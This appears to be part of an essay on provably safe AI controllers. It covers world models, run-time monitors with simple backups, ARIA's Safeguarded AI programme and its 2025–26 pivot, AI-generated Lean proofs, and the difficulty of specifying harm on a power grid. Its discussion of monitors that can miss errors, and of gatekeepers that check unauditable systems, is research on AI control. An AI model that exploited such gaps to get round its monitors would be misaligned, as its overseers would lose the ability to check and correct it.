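Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general defences. The first is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because outsiders can challenge assumptions they can see, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. The second is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system might have a model that no one could audit. That model would also only have to predict what affects the system's own plan, whereas a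 safety proof has to cover harmful side effects too.

### Checking the model during use

If the world model may be wrong, the system needs a way to detect when it is. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a run-time monitor with a trustworthy backup, because simply switching off a system that is driving a car can be dangerous. A grid controller also needs a backup that can keep the grid running.

A backup can also make the proof easier. In a design that Ammann describes, the backup works much like a shield. The verifier only has to show that the system will stay recoverable for about the next two steps, and if it can't, the backup takes over. The long-term guarantee then depends on the backup, which can be simple and cautious, and on the model, which must be accurate enough whenever the system relies on it.

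In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor checks the condition. Still, monitors can miss errors, and often did in the simulated building whose controller was 5% too weak. Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

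### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million programme was supposed to demonstrate this approach. Dalrymple's thesis divided the programme into three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to build verifiable controllers, and applications. He hoped a successful demonstration would help persuade governments and companies worldwide to use the most advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees.

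In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. ARIA moved that phase's £18 million to the tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Existing application projects could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

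Ammann then became programme director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to help society withstand attacks and accidents, starting with tools that let many AI agents write and verify secure software and hardware. One candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

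One of ARIA's stated reasons is that AI improved faster than expected. Another is that high-risk AI may become openly available, in which case a gatekeeper on one system would not restrain the others. None of the stated reasons is that modelling the physical world proved impossible, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. But ARIA has dropped the funding call most likely to test the original idea on a system like a power grid, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

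### AI-written proofs

Formal verification used to take so much expert labour that it was impractical for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for two examples. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

AI is reducing the human labour that formal proofs require. An engineer at the software research company Galois reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code completed many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that studied three existing codebases with almost no human labour. They wrote specifications, proved over 1,200 theorems in the proof language Lean, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. However, the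 agents chose what to prove, so the number of theorems does not show how many important properties they covered.

The most striking example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, about 85 times as many as the seL4 proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after confirming four things:

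- the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiles;
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement;
- several independent proof checkers accept the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran a separately written checker, as part of his own checks, on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on. It found no errors.

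Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks do not explain the proof, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians could still confirm it within a day. A gatekeeper would rely on the same arrangement, in which a powerful system finds a proof that people may not understand and a much simpler program checks it.

This success makes proof search look like a much smaller obstacle than it did in 2024, although Alpöge guided Claude for months. Better proof search does not help if a true statement about a large network has no proof of practical length, but a gatekeeper can accept only controllers that are easy to verify.

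### What the proof takes for granted

Software is an easier case than a power grid, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the rules of its language. But a proof covers only what its model includes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran many unusual inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the proof had assumed was correct.

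In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) expects effort to shift to writing specifications and models as proofs get easier to produce. Ammann likewise writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these carefully.

The grid shows why this is difficult. A controller that only has to keep the frequency stable could do so by cutting off customers whenever supply ran short. A designer might add a rule that at least 99% of customers must keep their power, but the other 1% could include a hospital. AI tools can help by searching for such cases, or for situations in which two proposed specifications conflict, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

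With a general rule against harm, designers would not have to list every case, but the rule needs a standard of comparison. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Dalrymple's thesis compares the AI controller with one that does nothing. On a power grid, doing nothing could itself cause a blackout, so almost any action might look harmless. The designers would need another baseline, such as the performance of the existing control system, and the guarantee would depend on that choice.

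The world model needs auditing too, and it keeps changing. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement that experts have already vetted carefully, and its meaning will not change. A grid model has thousands of parts, and it can become wrong when a company builds a data centre or a household installs solar panels. AI can help update the model and prove the controller safe again, but a proof checker cannot detect a power line missing from the model.
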